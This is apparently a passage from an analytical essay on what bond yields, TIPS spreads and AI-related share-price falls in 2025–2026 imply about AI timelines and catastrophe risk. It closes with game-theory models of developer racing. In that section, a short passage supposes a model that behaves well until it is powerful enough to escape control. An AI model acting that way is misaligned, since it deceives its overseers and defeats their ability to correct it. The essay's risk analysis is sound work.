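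The ratio hardly moved for short maturities, but at longer maturities ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS. The change was marginally significant starting at nine years and more significant for longer bonds. Andrews and Farboodi say they "strongly reject" the idea that beliefs about extreme outcomes explain everything, which seems a little too confident when some of the results are only marginally significant. Such beliefs could still explain some of the fall. The change in the ratio suggests that investors also lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

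Yields could also fall for other reasons, even if investors expect AI to raise growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss work by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy households. These households save a larger share of their money, so good news about AI increases the supply of savings and lowers interest rates.

Another possibility is that the people who buy safe bonds are not the ones who gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that models this. In its main scenario, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because wealth shifts to people who own risky assets, while those who rely on wages become poorer and want safe savings.

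Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found an effect in the opposite direction. It assumes that when AI replaces human workers, each household will control a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, and accept lower returns on productive capital to do so. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. So the direction of the effect depends on who will own the AI and who holds the bonds, neither of which can be inferred from yields alone.

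Good news about AI could also make the US government a safer borrower. The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would raise tax revenue and reduce the risk of holding government debt. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price, so this explanation has less support.

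Yields may also fall because investors want insurance against a harmful jump in AI productivity. The Federal Reserve economist Chen argues that AI shares provide such insurance. Government bonds can provide similar insurance if the government keeps paying its debts. If such a jump cuts household consumption by a quarter, an additional dollar becomes 1/0.75² = 1.78 times as valuable, assuming risk aversion of 2. A 1% annual chance of this lowers the safe interest rate by about 0.78 percentage points.

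If the same jump also has a 20% chance of killing everyone, which would make bonds worthless, the rate still falls by about 0.42 points. The rate rises only if the chance of extinction per jump exceeds about 44%. Yields could therefore fall while investors become more afraid of AI, and even of extinction.

None of these theories explains why yields did not rise when the Metaculus forecast moved further away. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases contained some good news about AI. They cite another Metaculus question, on whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. Its probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. That would mean the 13 releases were also encouraging, but less so than the others. However, nearly all of the difference between the two groups comes from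 releases in 2022 and 2023.

### High yields in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen a lot since these studies. On 3 December 2026, the ten-year US Treasury yield was 5.056% and the 30-year yield was 5.403%, according to *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (More, 2026). The 30-year yield had risen from a low of 4.632% in February to 5.664% in early October, according to *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (Morningstar, 2026).

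Ten-year TIPS auctions show how much of the rise is in real yields. The 2025 figures come from Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from a German market report, *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

| Ten-year US bonds | 20 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury yield | 4.00% | 5.05% |
| TIPS yield | 1.84% | 2.90% |
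| Difference, a rough measure of expected inflation | 2.16% | 2.15% |

The whole increase was in the real yield, which was the highest at a ten-year auction since July 2002. Real yields on 30-year bonds reached 3.19% on 23 November, according to another German report, *US-Anleihen* (2026). A forecaster applying Chow and colleagues' argument might conclude that investors have started to expect transformative AI.

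But inflation and the Federal Reserve could explain much of the rise. The Fed's preferred measure of consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, and investors expect the Fed to raise its policy rate, now 4%, on 9 December. A second *US-Anleihen* (2026) report notes that in October nearly all Fed officials thought further increases would be necessary. In August, Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributed most of the year's rise to an inflation shock.

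*Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* (Nagel, 2026) offers one explanation of how a central bank's fight against current inflation could affect real yields decades ahead. In its model, people base their long-run expectations on the inflation they have lived through, and they do not expect the central bank's response to reverse. Long-term real rates then move about as much as short-term ones. Five-year TIPS yielded 2.58% in late November, so real rates were high even for the next few years. Fed policy explains this more easily than a transformation in the 2030s or 2040s does.

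Demand for capital has increased too. *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026) reports a Fitch estimate that financially strong US companies outside the financial sector issued about $940 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, 33% more than a year earlier. The five big hyperscalers issued $277 billion, probably over a quarter of the total. Halperin said in March that borrowing for data centres was probably already raising interest rates.

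That part of the rise comes from AI, but it reflects what the borrowers expect to earn and would occur even if those expectations were wrong. A forecaster who has already counted record capital spending as evidence gains no new evidence from it.

AI's contribution to the 30-year real yield of 3.19% depends on what the yield would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. If it would have been 2%, the other 1.19 points could mean that investors see about a 30% chance that money will be worthless by 2056. If inflation, the Fed and ordinary borrowing would have brought it to 3.19% anyway, the yield implies no such chance. The ten-year real yield reached a record 4.41% in January 2000, during the dot-com boom, so real rates can be much higher than today's without any expectation of transformative AI.

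### Why bonds are a poor guide to extinction risk

Even if economists could isolate the effect of AI on real yields, they would not know whether it came from expected growth or fear of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, a rise of one percentage point could mean that investors expect annual growth to be half a point higher, which would make people about 5% richer after ten years. It could also mean that they see a 1% annual chance of extinction, or nearly 10% over the same ten years. Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) doesn't separate the two explanations, because extinction and unlimited abundance would both make money worthless.

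Halperin points out that extinction risk lowers share prices, while growth may raise them. Higher growth also raises the discount rate, however, so it can lower share prices too, and looking at shares alongside bonds may not show which of the two investors expect. Take the earlier share with a $4 dividend, a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, which is worth $100. If growth in the whole economy and in the dividend rises by one point, the required return rises by two, and the share is worth 4/(0.10 − 0.05) = $80. If growth stays the same but investors see a 1% annual chance of extinction, the required return rises to 9%, and the share is worth 4/(0.09 − 0.04) = $80. Shares in an AI company whose profits grew much faster than the economy could still rise on good news.

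Extinction also differs from other financial risks because nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet. Suppose an investor is convinced that AI will kill everyone in 2040. She can borrow 30-year bonds, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply. If other investors come to share her fears and the yield rises by one percentage point, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about 26% of its price, and she profits. If they stay calm until 2040, she pays the costs of the position for 14 years and gets nothing. Her profit depends on whether other investors become afraid while she still has time to spend the money.

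She could instead borrow as much as possible and spend it now. But few lenders offer large long-term loans without collateral, and she would have to repay the debt if she were wrong. Someone who sees only a small chance of extinction has even less reason to borrow this way. The equation requires only that people value next year's money 1% less if they see a 1% chance of extinction, but few households are likely to adjust their savings so precisely. Pension funds and insurers, which buy many long-term bonds, also have little reason to adjust, because they need to meet their obligations only if people survive to be paid.

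Investors who correctly predict rapid growth can collect their winnings, even if extra money matters less to them by then. This gives them more reason to trade on their predictions than investors who expect extinction. Low real yields are therefore stronger evidence against a widespread expectation of explosive growth than against a serious risk of extinction.

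## What set off the AI share-price falls of 2025 and 2026

Bond yields show only roughly how investors react to AI news. Share prices often react within days, and looking at which companies lose most can suggest what investors are worried about. Between January 2025 and November 2026, shares in AI companies or their competitors fell sharply at least five times.

| Episode | Size of the fall | Reported trigger | Kind of news | What it implied about AI capability |
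|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Nasdaq-100 down 3.0%, Nvidia down 17.0% | A Chinese model close to the best American ones at a far lower price | Cheaper AI | Faster progress for the same money |
| Claude Cowork, to 4 February 2026 | US software shares lost about $830 billion in six days | Anthropic's add-ons for legal, sales and other office work | More useful AI products | Slightly faster progress |
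| Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 | Nasdaq-100 down 3.1%, Zhipu AI down 35.1% | Another strong Chinese model | More competition | More developers near the frontier |
| Call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Worldwide fall in AI and chip shares, which chip shares made up in about a week | A proposal by Anthropic's chief executive | Expected spending | Nothing directly |
| Autumn rout, 6 October to 20 November 2026 | S&P 500 down more than 11%, or about $8 trillion | Interest rates, US elections, Nvidia's leadership, debt | Financing and politics | Little or nothing |

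Three of the five falls followed the launch of a better or cheaper AI product. None of the five had a disappointing AI model as its main reported trigger.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the share-price falls that followed the releases of two Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek's R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also said that training R1's base model cost $5.6 million, compared with Stanford's estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Outside analysts later questioned DeepSeek's cost claims.

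Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It came third on an index of reasoning, coding and knowledge tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, but it was not a bargain like R1. Running the whole index with K3 cost $2,437, which was 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly four times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
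| Nasdaq-100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost most. Taboga argues that R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, which hurt Nvidia, while K3 only added one more supplier at roughly the existing price. K3 hurt Zhipu AI and MiniMax most, two Chinese developers that sell similar models and have few other businesses. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses in other areas, barely moved.

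Taboga does not claim that the models caused these price changes. Many companies were reporting earnings during both periods. The R1 fall also came several days after the release, once adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated.

The July fall coincided with even more other news. US attacks on Iran had pushed up oil prices and revived fears of inflation, according to Towfighi and Isidore's (2026) CNN report, *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances*. The memory-chip maker Micron had already lost more than a fifth of its value since late June. Alphabet fell 4% on the day of K3's release, after reports that it was delaying its next flagship model. So more than half of Alphabet's loss in the table may reflect slow progress at Google rather than fast progress at Moonshot.

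Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected cheap AI to need fewer chips were wrong, at least for the next year and a half. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but use of those models still grew almost fortyfold.

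Taboga calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. If each answer needs a tenth of the computing power and people ask for 25 times as many answers, demand for computing power rises to 2.5 times its previous level.

A forecaster who took Nvidia's fall as a sign that AI was stalling would have updated in the wrong direction. If a release like R1 is twice as likely when progress is not stalling as when it is, it should raise the estimated chance of catastrophe from 17% to 18.3%, even if AI shares fall. High capex also raised it in the earlier example.

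K3 is also relevant to racing because it brought one more developer close to the frontier. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep finished models in reserve for such moments. Taboga notes that the timing fits this theory but that no public evidence confirms it.

### The software sell-off after Claude Cowork

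Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that reads a user's files, organises folders and drafts documents. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic added plug-ins for work such as law, sales and data analysis. According to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*, these plug-ins tell Claude how to do a job and which tools and data to use. They were mainly a better way to use an existing model, so they were only weak evidence about what the most advanced AI could do.

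The following Tuesday, 3 February, an investment fund that tracks the US software industry fell 5.69% (Gold and Towfighi, 2026, *Anthropic’s new AI tool sends shudders through software stocks*). Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost 15.8%, its largest one-day fall on record, and LegalZoom lost almost 20%. An analyst at the investment firm Schroders argued that many software companies charge per user, so they earn less if AI lets their customers do the same work with fewer people (The Straits Times, *An AI threat is causing a sell-off in software and advertising stocks*).

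The plug-ins cannot have caused the whole fall. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 software and services index lost about $830 billion over six straight sessions ending on 4 February. So the fall began on 28 January, two days before Anthropic launched the plug-ins.

Similar falls followed other AI products. Shares in financial-services companies fell on 5 February after Anthropic released an updated Claude that could analyse company filings, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). Shares in security-software companies fell later that month, when Anthropic introduced a tool that finds and patches software vulnerabilities, as *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* reports. In November, Microsoft's shares fell about 2% after Anthropic launched a rival to Excel,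 according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026).

Any one of these falls could be a coincidence, but together they suggest that investors mark down companies whose products AI might replace. It is less clear whether those investors are right. A Barclays analyst doubted in February that general AI models could replace specialist expertise, and Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each recovered more than 1% the next day.

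### The call for a slowdown in September

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down, and other industry leaders agreed. AI and chip shares then fell worldwide, according to Investing News Network's review of the year (2026). Chip shares recovered within about a week, as Meta's new AI assistant became popular.

Investors moved money out of chip companies and into software and the big technology companies. This partly reversed February's pattern. It makes sense if investors expected slower AI development, because chipmakers would then sell less and software companies would have more time before AI replaced their products.

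The fall alone doesn't show how capable AI was. Amodei might have wanted a slowdown because progress was unexpectedly fast, while investors sold chip shares because they expected less spending. Forecasters can read Amodei's reasons directly, so they learn almost nothing more from the price reaction.

### The rout of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both reached record highs on 6 October 2026. By 20 November the S&P 500 had lost about $8 trillion of market value, according to *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Nasdaq fell 10% in the last week of that period, its worst week since March 2020, according to *The AI boom had a really bad week*, an NPR report carried by NHPR. More than half of that fall came on the Friday, when the index dropped 5.28% and lost the rest of its gains for the year (AFP, *Has AI's honeymoon ended on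 Wall Street?*, 2026).

Interest rates were one of the reported causes. The Federal Reserve had raised its policy rate in September for the first time in more than three years. In mid-October inflation was higher than expected, and CoreWeave's shares fell 24% within days, according to *The AI stock market wobble is a reminder*, a Wall Street Journal column in Mint. On 6 November strong employment figures raised the odds of another rate increase in December from 70% to 78%, according to *Nasdaq rebounds but posts fourth straight weekly decline*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

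The midterm elections were another trigger. Democrats won both houses of Congress after promising stricter AI regulation and slower construction of data centres. They also won the governorship of Texas, where companies are building many data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq had its worst day in almost two years and lost about $2.5 trillion of market value, according to a Wall Street Journal chronology in Hindustan Times, *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street*.

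In this hypothetical scenario, Nvidia's chief executive resigns a week later over a personal scandal. Nvidia loses $573 billion of market value in a week, the largest weekly loss of any company on record. When the board reinstates him on 23 November, its shares jump 33% and the S&P 500 regains about $3 trillion. His job has no direct bearing on what AI models can do, but it may affect how much computing power AI companies can afford, because he built up Nvidia's practice of financing its own customers.

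Hedge funds probably made the swings larger. In the summer, AI hardware shares made up about 40% of the net holdings of Morgan Stanley's hedge-fund clients. Analysts quoted in *黃仁勳復職也沒用？* (United Daily News, Taiwan, 2026) attribute much of November's turbulence to funds that had bought these shares with borrowed money and had to sell when prices fell.

Suppose a fund with $100 of its own money borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. If the shares fall 10%, it has $180 of shares and $80 of its own money. To return to $2 of shares for each $1 of its own money, it must sell $20 of shares, which pushes prices down further. Such selling depends on how much the fund has borrowed, and can happen even if its managers haven't changed their minds about AI.

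AI shares kept falling despite good business news. Nvidia's shares fell almost 14% on 20 November, the same week it reported quarterly revenue above $100 billion for the first time. Shares in the server maker HPE fell 16.3% on 24 November after it raised its revenue forecast, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce*.

### Lower prices for the same earnings

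Investors in technology shares mostly use the forward price-to-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. Nvidia's ratio had dropped from 23 to 15 by mid-October even though its shares had risen 15%, so analysts must have raised their profit forecasts by about 76% (1.15 × 23/15 = 1.76). By late November the ratio for technology companies worldwide was below 13, half its January level and the lowest since 2012, according to United Daily News.

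The Nasdaq was then close to where it had started the year. If share prices worldwide were also little changed, the ratio halved because profit forecasts had roughly doubled. Analysts had not lost confidence in the coming year, so the fall in prices must have come from doubts about later years or from a higher discount rate.

The earlier example of a share with a $4 dividend shows roughly how much interest rates can explain. At $100, the share costs 25 times next year's cash. Ten-year real yields rose by about one percentage point in the year to November, and an equal rise in the required return, to 9%, would lower the ratio to 20. Halving the original ratio to 12.5 would take a four-point rise in the required return, zero long-run growth, or a mix of the two.

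Rising interest rates also don't explain the later part of the rout well. In late November the ten-year Treasury yield dropped below 4.9%, half a percentage point below its October high, because frightened investors were buying safe bonds. On 1 December the yield jumped from 4.93% to 5.05%, but AI shares rose, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

Doubts about later years probably explain more of the falls. John Belton of Gabelli Funds told the Wall Street Journal that investors had started to expect hyperscalers' capital spending to peak in 2027 and decline in 2028 (*Wall Street Can't Seem to Find Its Footing*, Hindustan Times). Such expectations can greatly reduce a chipmaker's value even when its forecasts for next year are excellent.

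The losses were largest among companies that depend on data-centre construction. In November up to the 27th, the memory maker Sandisk lost almost half its value and the neocloud Nebius 45%, while Nvidia, Marvell and Micron each lost more than a quarter. Amazon and Meta were roughly flat, and Alphabet fell only 2.4%. This pattern suggests that investors expected less construction, but it does not show why. Hyperscalers could keep earning money from their existing models and data centres whether construction slowed because AI had stopped improving or because lenders were no longer willing to wait for returns.

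So far, the cuts are only a forecast. Mint's *Has the AI bubble already burst?* (2026), another Wall Street Journal column, warns that falling shares could lead companies to cut their investment plans, which would hurt suppliers and their lenders. Neither this column nor the later report with Belton's remark mentions a hyperscaler that had made such cuts.

Share prices had partly recovered by 1 December. The S&P 500 was 5.3% below its record, and Nvidia, which had lost nearly half its value, was about 34% below its peak. South Korea reported record exports of $121.6 billion for November, more than double the figure a year earlier, largely because of computer chips. Higher chip prices inflate that total, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand for AI hardware.

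### What lenders were worried about

The bond market showed signs of trouble before the worst share-price falls. In September, AI-related companies sold $13 billion of riskier, high-yield bonds, and then that market practically closed. In October, the price of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default hit a record high, according to the data provider Solve.

CoreWeave had the most trouble. By 15 October one of its bonds, due in 2031, yielded over ten percentage points more than similar US government debt, which traders regard as a sign of distress. If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, an extra ten points a year would cover their losses if about 17% of such companies defaulted each year (10/0.6). Lenders also want to be paid for bearing the risk, so they probably expected a default rate below 17% a year. By 25 November CoreWeave notes due in 2031, issued only in April,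 were trading at about 72 cents on the dollar.

The extra yield that lenders demanded on bonds from Oracle and SpaceX kept rising after Nvidia's recovery on 23 November. S&P also put Nvidia's AA credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade because of its management problems. For investment-grade companies in general, however, the extra yield was only at its highest since May 2025.

Lenders gain less than shareholders if AI transforms the economy, because a CoreWeave bond pays only what the company promised. But they can lose money if data centres earn even slightly less than expected, since a heavily indebted company may then be unable to pay. Bond prices therefore depend mostly on the risk of default, and they can fall even as the most optimistic forecasts for AI become more plausible.

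The credit market may still affect AI timelines by limiting how much companies can build. CoreWeave says it will not sell ordinary bonds at current prices and will borrow against its customers' contracts instead. On 30 November, its banks began selling a loan backed by a Meta contract. If this works, customers with strong credit, such as Meta, can still get their data centres built, while start-ups with weaker credit may have to wait.

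### November's capability results

AI capabilities kept improving after the election sell-off. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days later, on 9 November. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) from the research group Epoch AI. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

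The jump was larger on a test closer to paid work, the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's launch announcement reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

On 23 November, the day of Huang's return, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. The conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method using a reasonable (polynomial) number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs.

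Investors may still have had good reasons to sell. A mathematical proof brings in no revenue, and in *After the Bubble Bursts* the economist Paul Krugman calls AI remarkable but doubts that the companies paying for it will capture enough of its benefits. On 8 October the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI's projected annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than some investors expected. That could mean that demand for AI was weak or that customers had gone to OpenAI's competitors.

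Forecasters should give these capability results far more weight than the share prices. In the first worked example, the chance of a stall was 4.8% after strong test results and a market fall, assuming that a stall made the fall twice as likely. Most of the reported causes of the autumn rout, such as an election and a scandal at Nvidia, would have been about as likely with or without a stall. The rout's likelihood ratio should therefore be closer to 1, and the chance of a stall closer to 2.4%.

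### Share prices around 65 model releases

Famous market falls are a biased sample of reactions to AI releases, because people tend to forget the releases after which little happened. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studies 65 release events between March 2024 and March 2026. It counts 29 as frontier releases, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The other 36 come from companies such as xAI, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot.

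They first build an index of AI use from OpenRouter data. It combines weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users. For each US company, they then estimate a regression over 13 weeks at a time:

rᵢₜ = a + b·mₜ + βᵢ·AIₜ + eᵢₜ

Here rᵢₜ is the return on company i's shares in week t, mₜ is the return on the whole market, AIₜ is the index of AI use and eᵢₜ is everything else. The company's "AI beta", βᵢ, measures how much its shares tend to gain when AI use grows quickly. Before each release, Borri and colleagues rank companies by AI beta. They then subtract the lowest fifth's return from the highest fifth's.

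The table shows this difference. The adjusted figures exclude the returns normal for shares with similar characteristics, such as company size, profitability and recent price gains. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error. A value of about 2 is significant at the 5% level, and about 1.65 at the 10% level.

| Releases | Trading days | Difference (t-statistic) | Adjusted difference (t-statistic) |
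|---|---|---|---|
| 29 frontier | Day before to day after | 1.13% (2.59) | 0.61% (1.62) |
| 29 frontier | Release day and next day | 0.70% (1.95) | 0.45% (1.53) |
| 29 frontier | Release day to fifth day after | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.93% (1.80) |
| 36 others | Day before to day after | 0.46% (1.49) | 0.28% (1.19) |
| 36 others | Release day and next day | 0.38% (1.58) | 0.15% (0.86) |
| 36 others | Release day to fifth day after | 0.98% (2.60) | 0.25% (0.72) |

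Companies with high AI betas did better than those with low ones after frontier releases, but the evidence is much weaker after the adjustment, when only the longest window is significant, and only at the 10% level. Borri and colleagues describe the response to other releases as more muted. However, the responses to the two groups of releases differ by only 0.75 percentage points in the longest window before adjustment. The standard error of that difference is about 0.65 if the two estimates are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

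The study measures only the difference between exposed companies and the others, so it does not show that AI shares rise when a new model comes out. The difference would be the same 1.73 points if exposed companies fell by 1% and the others by 2.73%. Companies outside the technology sector can also have high AI betas. The travel site Expedia and the power company NRG Energy have some of the highest, while the chipmaker AMD has one of the lowest, and the average for high-tech companies is close to zero.

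The study does support the claim that frontier releases change investors' views about which companies will gain from AI. Even this may be true only of the period studied, since the data end before Kimi K3 and the autumn rout. Companies with high AI betas also did better in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34% a week, so model news is not the only reason for their gains.

### How far to trust the reported causes

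Most of the explanations given for these falls are weak evidence because they come from journalists and the investors they interviewed, who often had only a few hours to find a cause. Glasserman and colleagues showed that even careful analysis of the news explains very little of how shares move on a given day.

Experts disagreed about what caused the autumn rout. A strategist at the investment firm Man Group mainly blamed the elections and interest rates, and considered Huang's departure secondary. Joseph Zidle of Cresset Capital emphasised nervous lenders. Other analysts blamed forced selling by hedge funds. All of these could have contributed, but nobody has measured how much each did.

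It is also easy to find an explanation for a price move after it happens. On 1 December Anthropic, which had listed its shares in November, announced that its models had found a theoretical way to solve mathematical problems used in encryption. Its shares fell more than 4% that day, then rose to a gain of 5.2%. A reporter could have explained the fall by saying that the discovery frightened investors, and the rise a few hours later by saying that it impressed them.

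A reported cause should therefore change a forecaster's estimate only a little. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster first puts the chance that a new AI model caused a particular fall at 30%. Reporters would blame the model 90% of the time if it was the cause, and 50% of the time if it only came out in the same week. After reading a report that blames the model, the forecaster should raise the estimate to about 44%.

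News is more likely to explain a share-price move if the move came right after it and was much larger for the company concerned than for others. Huang's return meets both conditions, since Nvidia gained 33% that day and the Nasdaq 6.5%. The release of the plug-ins is a weaker explanation for February's software sell-off, because prices had already started to fall.

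## Models of how competition changes risk

Researchers have used game theory to study how racing between AI developers affects the risk of catastrophe. Game theory is a way to work out what each player would do if everyone expected the others to follow their own interests. The earlier contest models explained why rivals might overspend on data centres, and the models below add a chance that the contest ends in catastrophe. Nobody can fit these models to data on past AI catastrophes, so they are more useful for finding the conditions that make racing dangerous than for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

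### Three routes from racing to catastrophe

Racing could increase the risk in three ways. Developers might put less effort into safety at a given pace of progress, for instance by giving safety research 5% of their computing power instead of 10%. They might shorten the takeoff period, the time between AI automating AI engineering and AI surpassing top human experts in every field. They would have less time to learn how to control each new system. Or they might bring the whole process forward, so advanced AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2035.

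A forecaster's timelines already account for competition making AI arrive earlier. For a given arrival date, competition can raise the risk only by reducing safety effort or shortening the takeoff period.

Whether a longer takeoff changes a forecaster's timelines depends on which milestone they are forecasting. Suppose AI automates AI engineering in January 2030. If takeoff lasts 18 months, AI surpasses the top experts in mid-2031, and if it lasts 69 months, in autumn 2035. Switching from the shorter takeoff to the longer one would leave a forecast for automated engineering unchanged but move a forecast for surpassing the experts more than four years later. A forecaster who makes that second adjustment should not count the same delay again as a benefit of weaker racing.

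### A race without a calendar

The best-known model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), covers only safety effort, not timing. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

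A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe AI is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, a team that lowers its safety level s by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth s, so this adds 0.01 × s to its expected payoff. But its AI is also more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Cutting safety therefore raises the team's expected payoff as long as s is above 0.5. Both teams end up at a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

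In general, s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams instead of two, the safety level drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity between AI companies and halving it changes the result so much.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If both teams know both capabilities and e = 1, the leader can only maintain a safety level equal to its lead, because a rival that took no precautions could otherwise overtake it. The average lead in the two-team example is one third, so the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The risk is also 67% if each team knows only its own capability.

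More teams usually increase the risk, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

How information about capabilities affects risk depends on the model's set-up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

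Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety only slows a team down, but customers may pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest a lot in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. It adds that the race for market dominance is likely to limit this investment, citing reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects government and business customers to be more cautious than consumers.

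These arguments apply best to failures that customers notice. A company will lose sales if its AI agent deletes files, but if its model behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control, sales won't fall until it is too late to prevent the harm. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable and still increase the risk of catastrophe.

### Takeoff in 18 months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the length of the takeoff period. Three companies each choose a constant share of their computing power for research on more capable AI. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. The danger at each moment is

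λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. The term h(F) is the danger of having a system that capable, and k(F) × dF/dt is the danger of moving quickly to a more capable one. S is accumulated safety knowledge. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%.

Slower development therefore exposes the companies to dangerous systems for more months, but they know more about safety when they reach each level. If they learned nothing from safety research, going slower would increase the risk, so racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

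The companies also compete for a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning against a given rival by 2.5. If any of the three companies causes a catastrophe, all three lose their entire value.

Suppose all three companies are racing and they all delay by one month. The total danger over the takeoff period falls by 0.083, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Each company loses only 0.25% of its value, because nobody gets ahead.

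If one company delays alone, the danger falls by only a third as much, or 0.028. This raises the company's expected value by about 2.8%. But it loses 0.25% by waiting and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize, so it gains nothing overall. Its rivals benefit from the lower danger too, but the company has no reason to count their gains. The hazard externality is the part of the risk one developer creates that falls on everyone else.

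In general, racing companies stop slowing down when

V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

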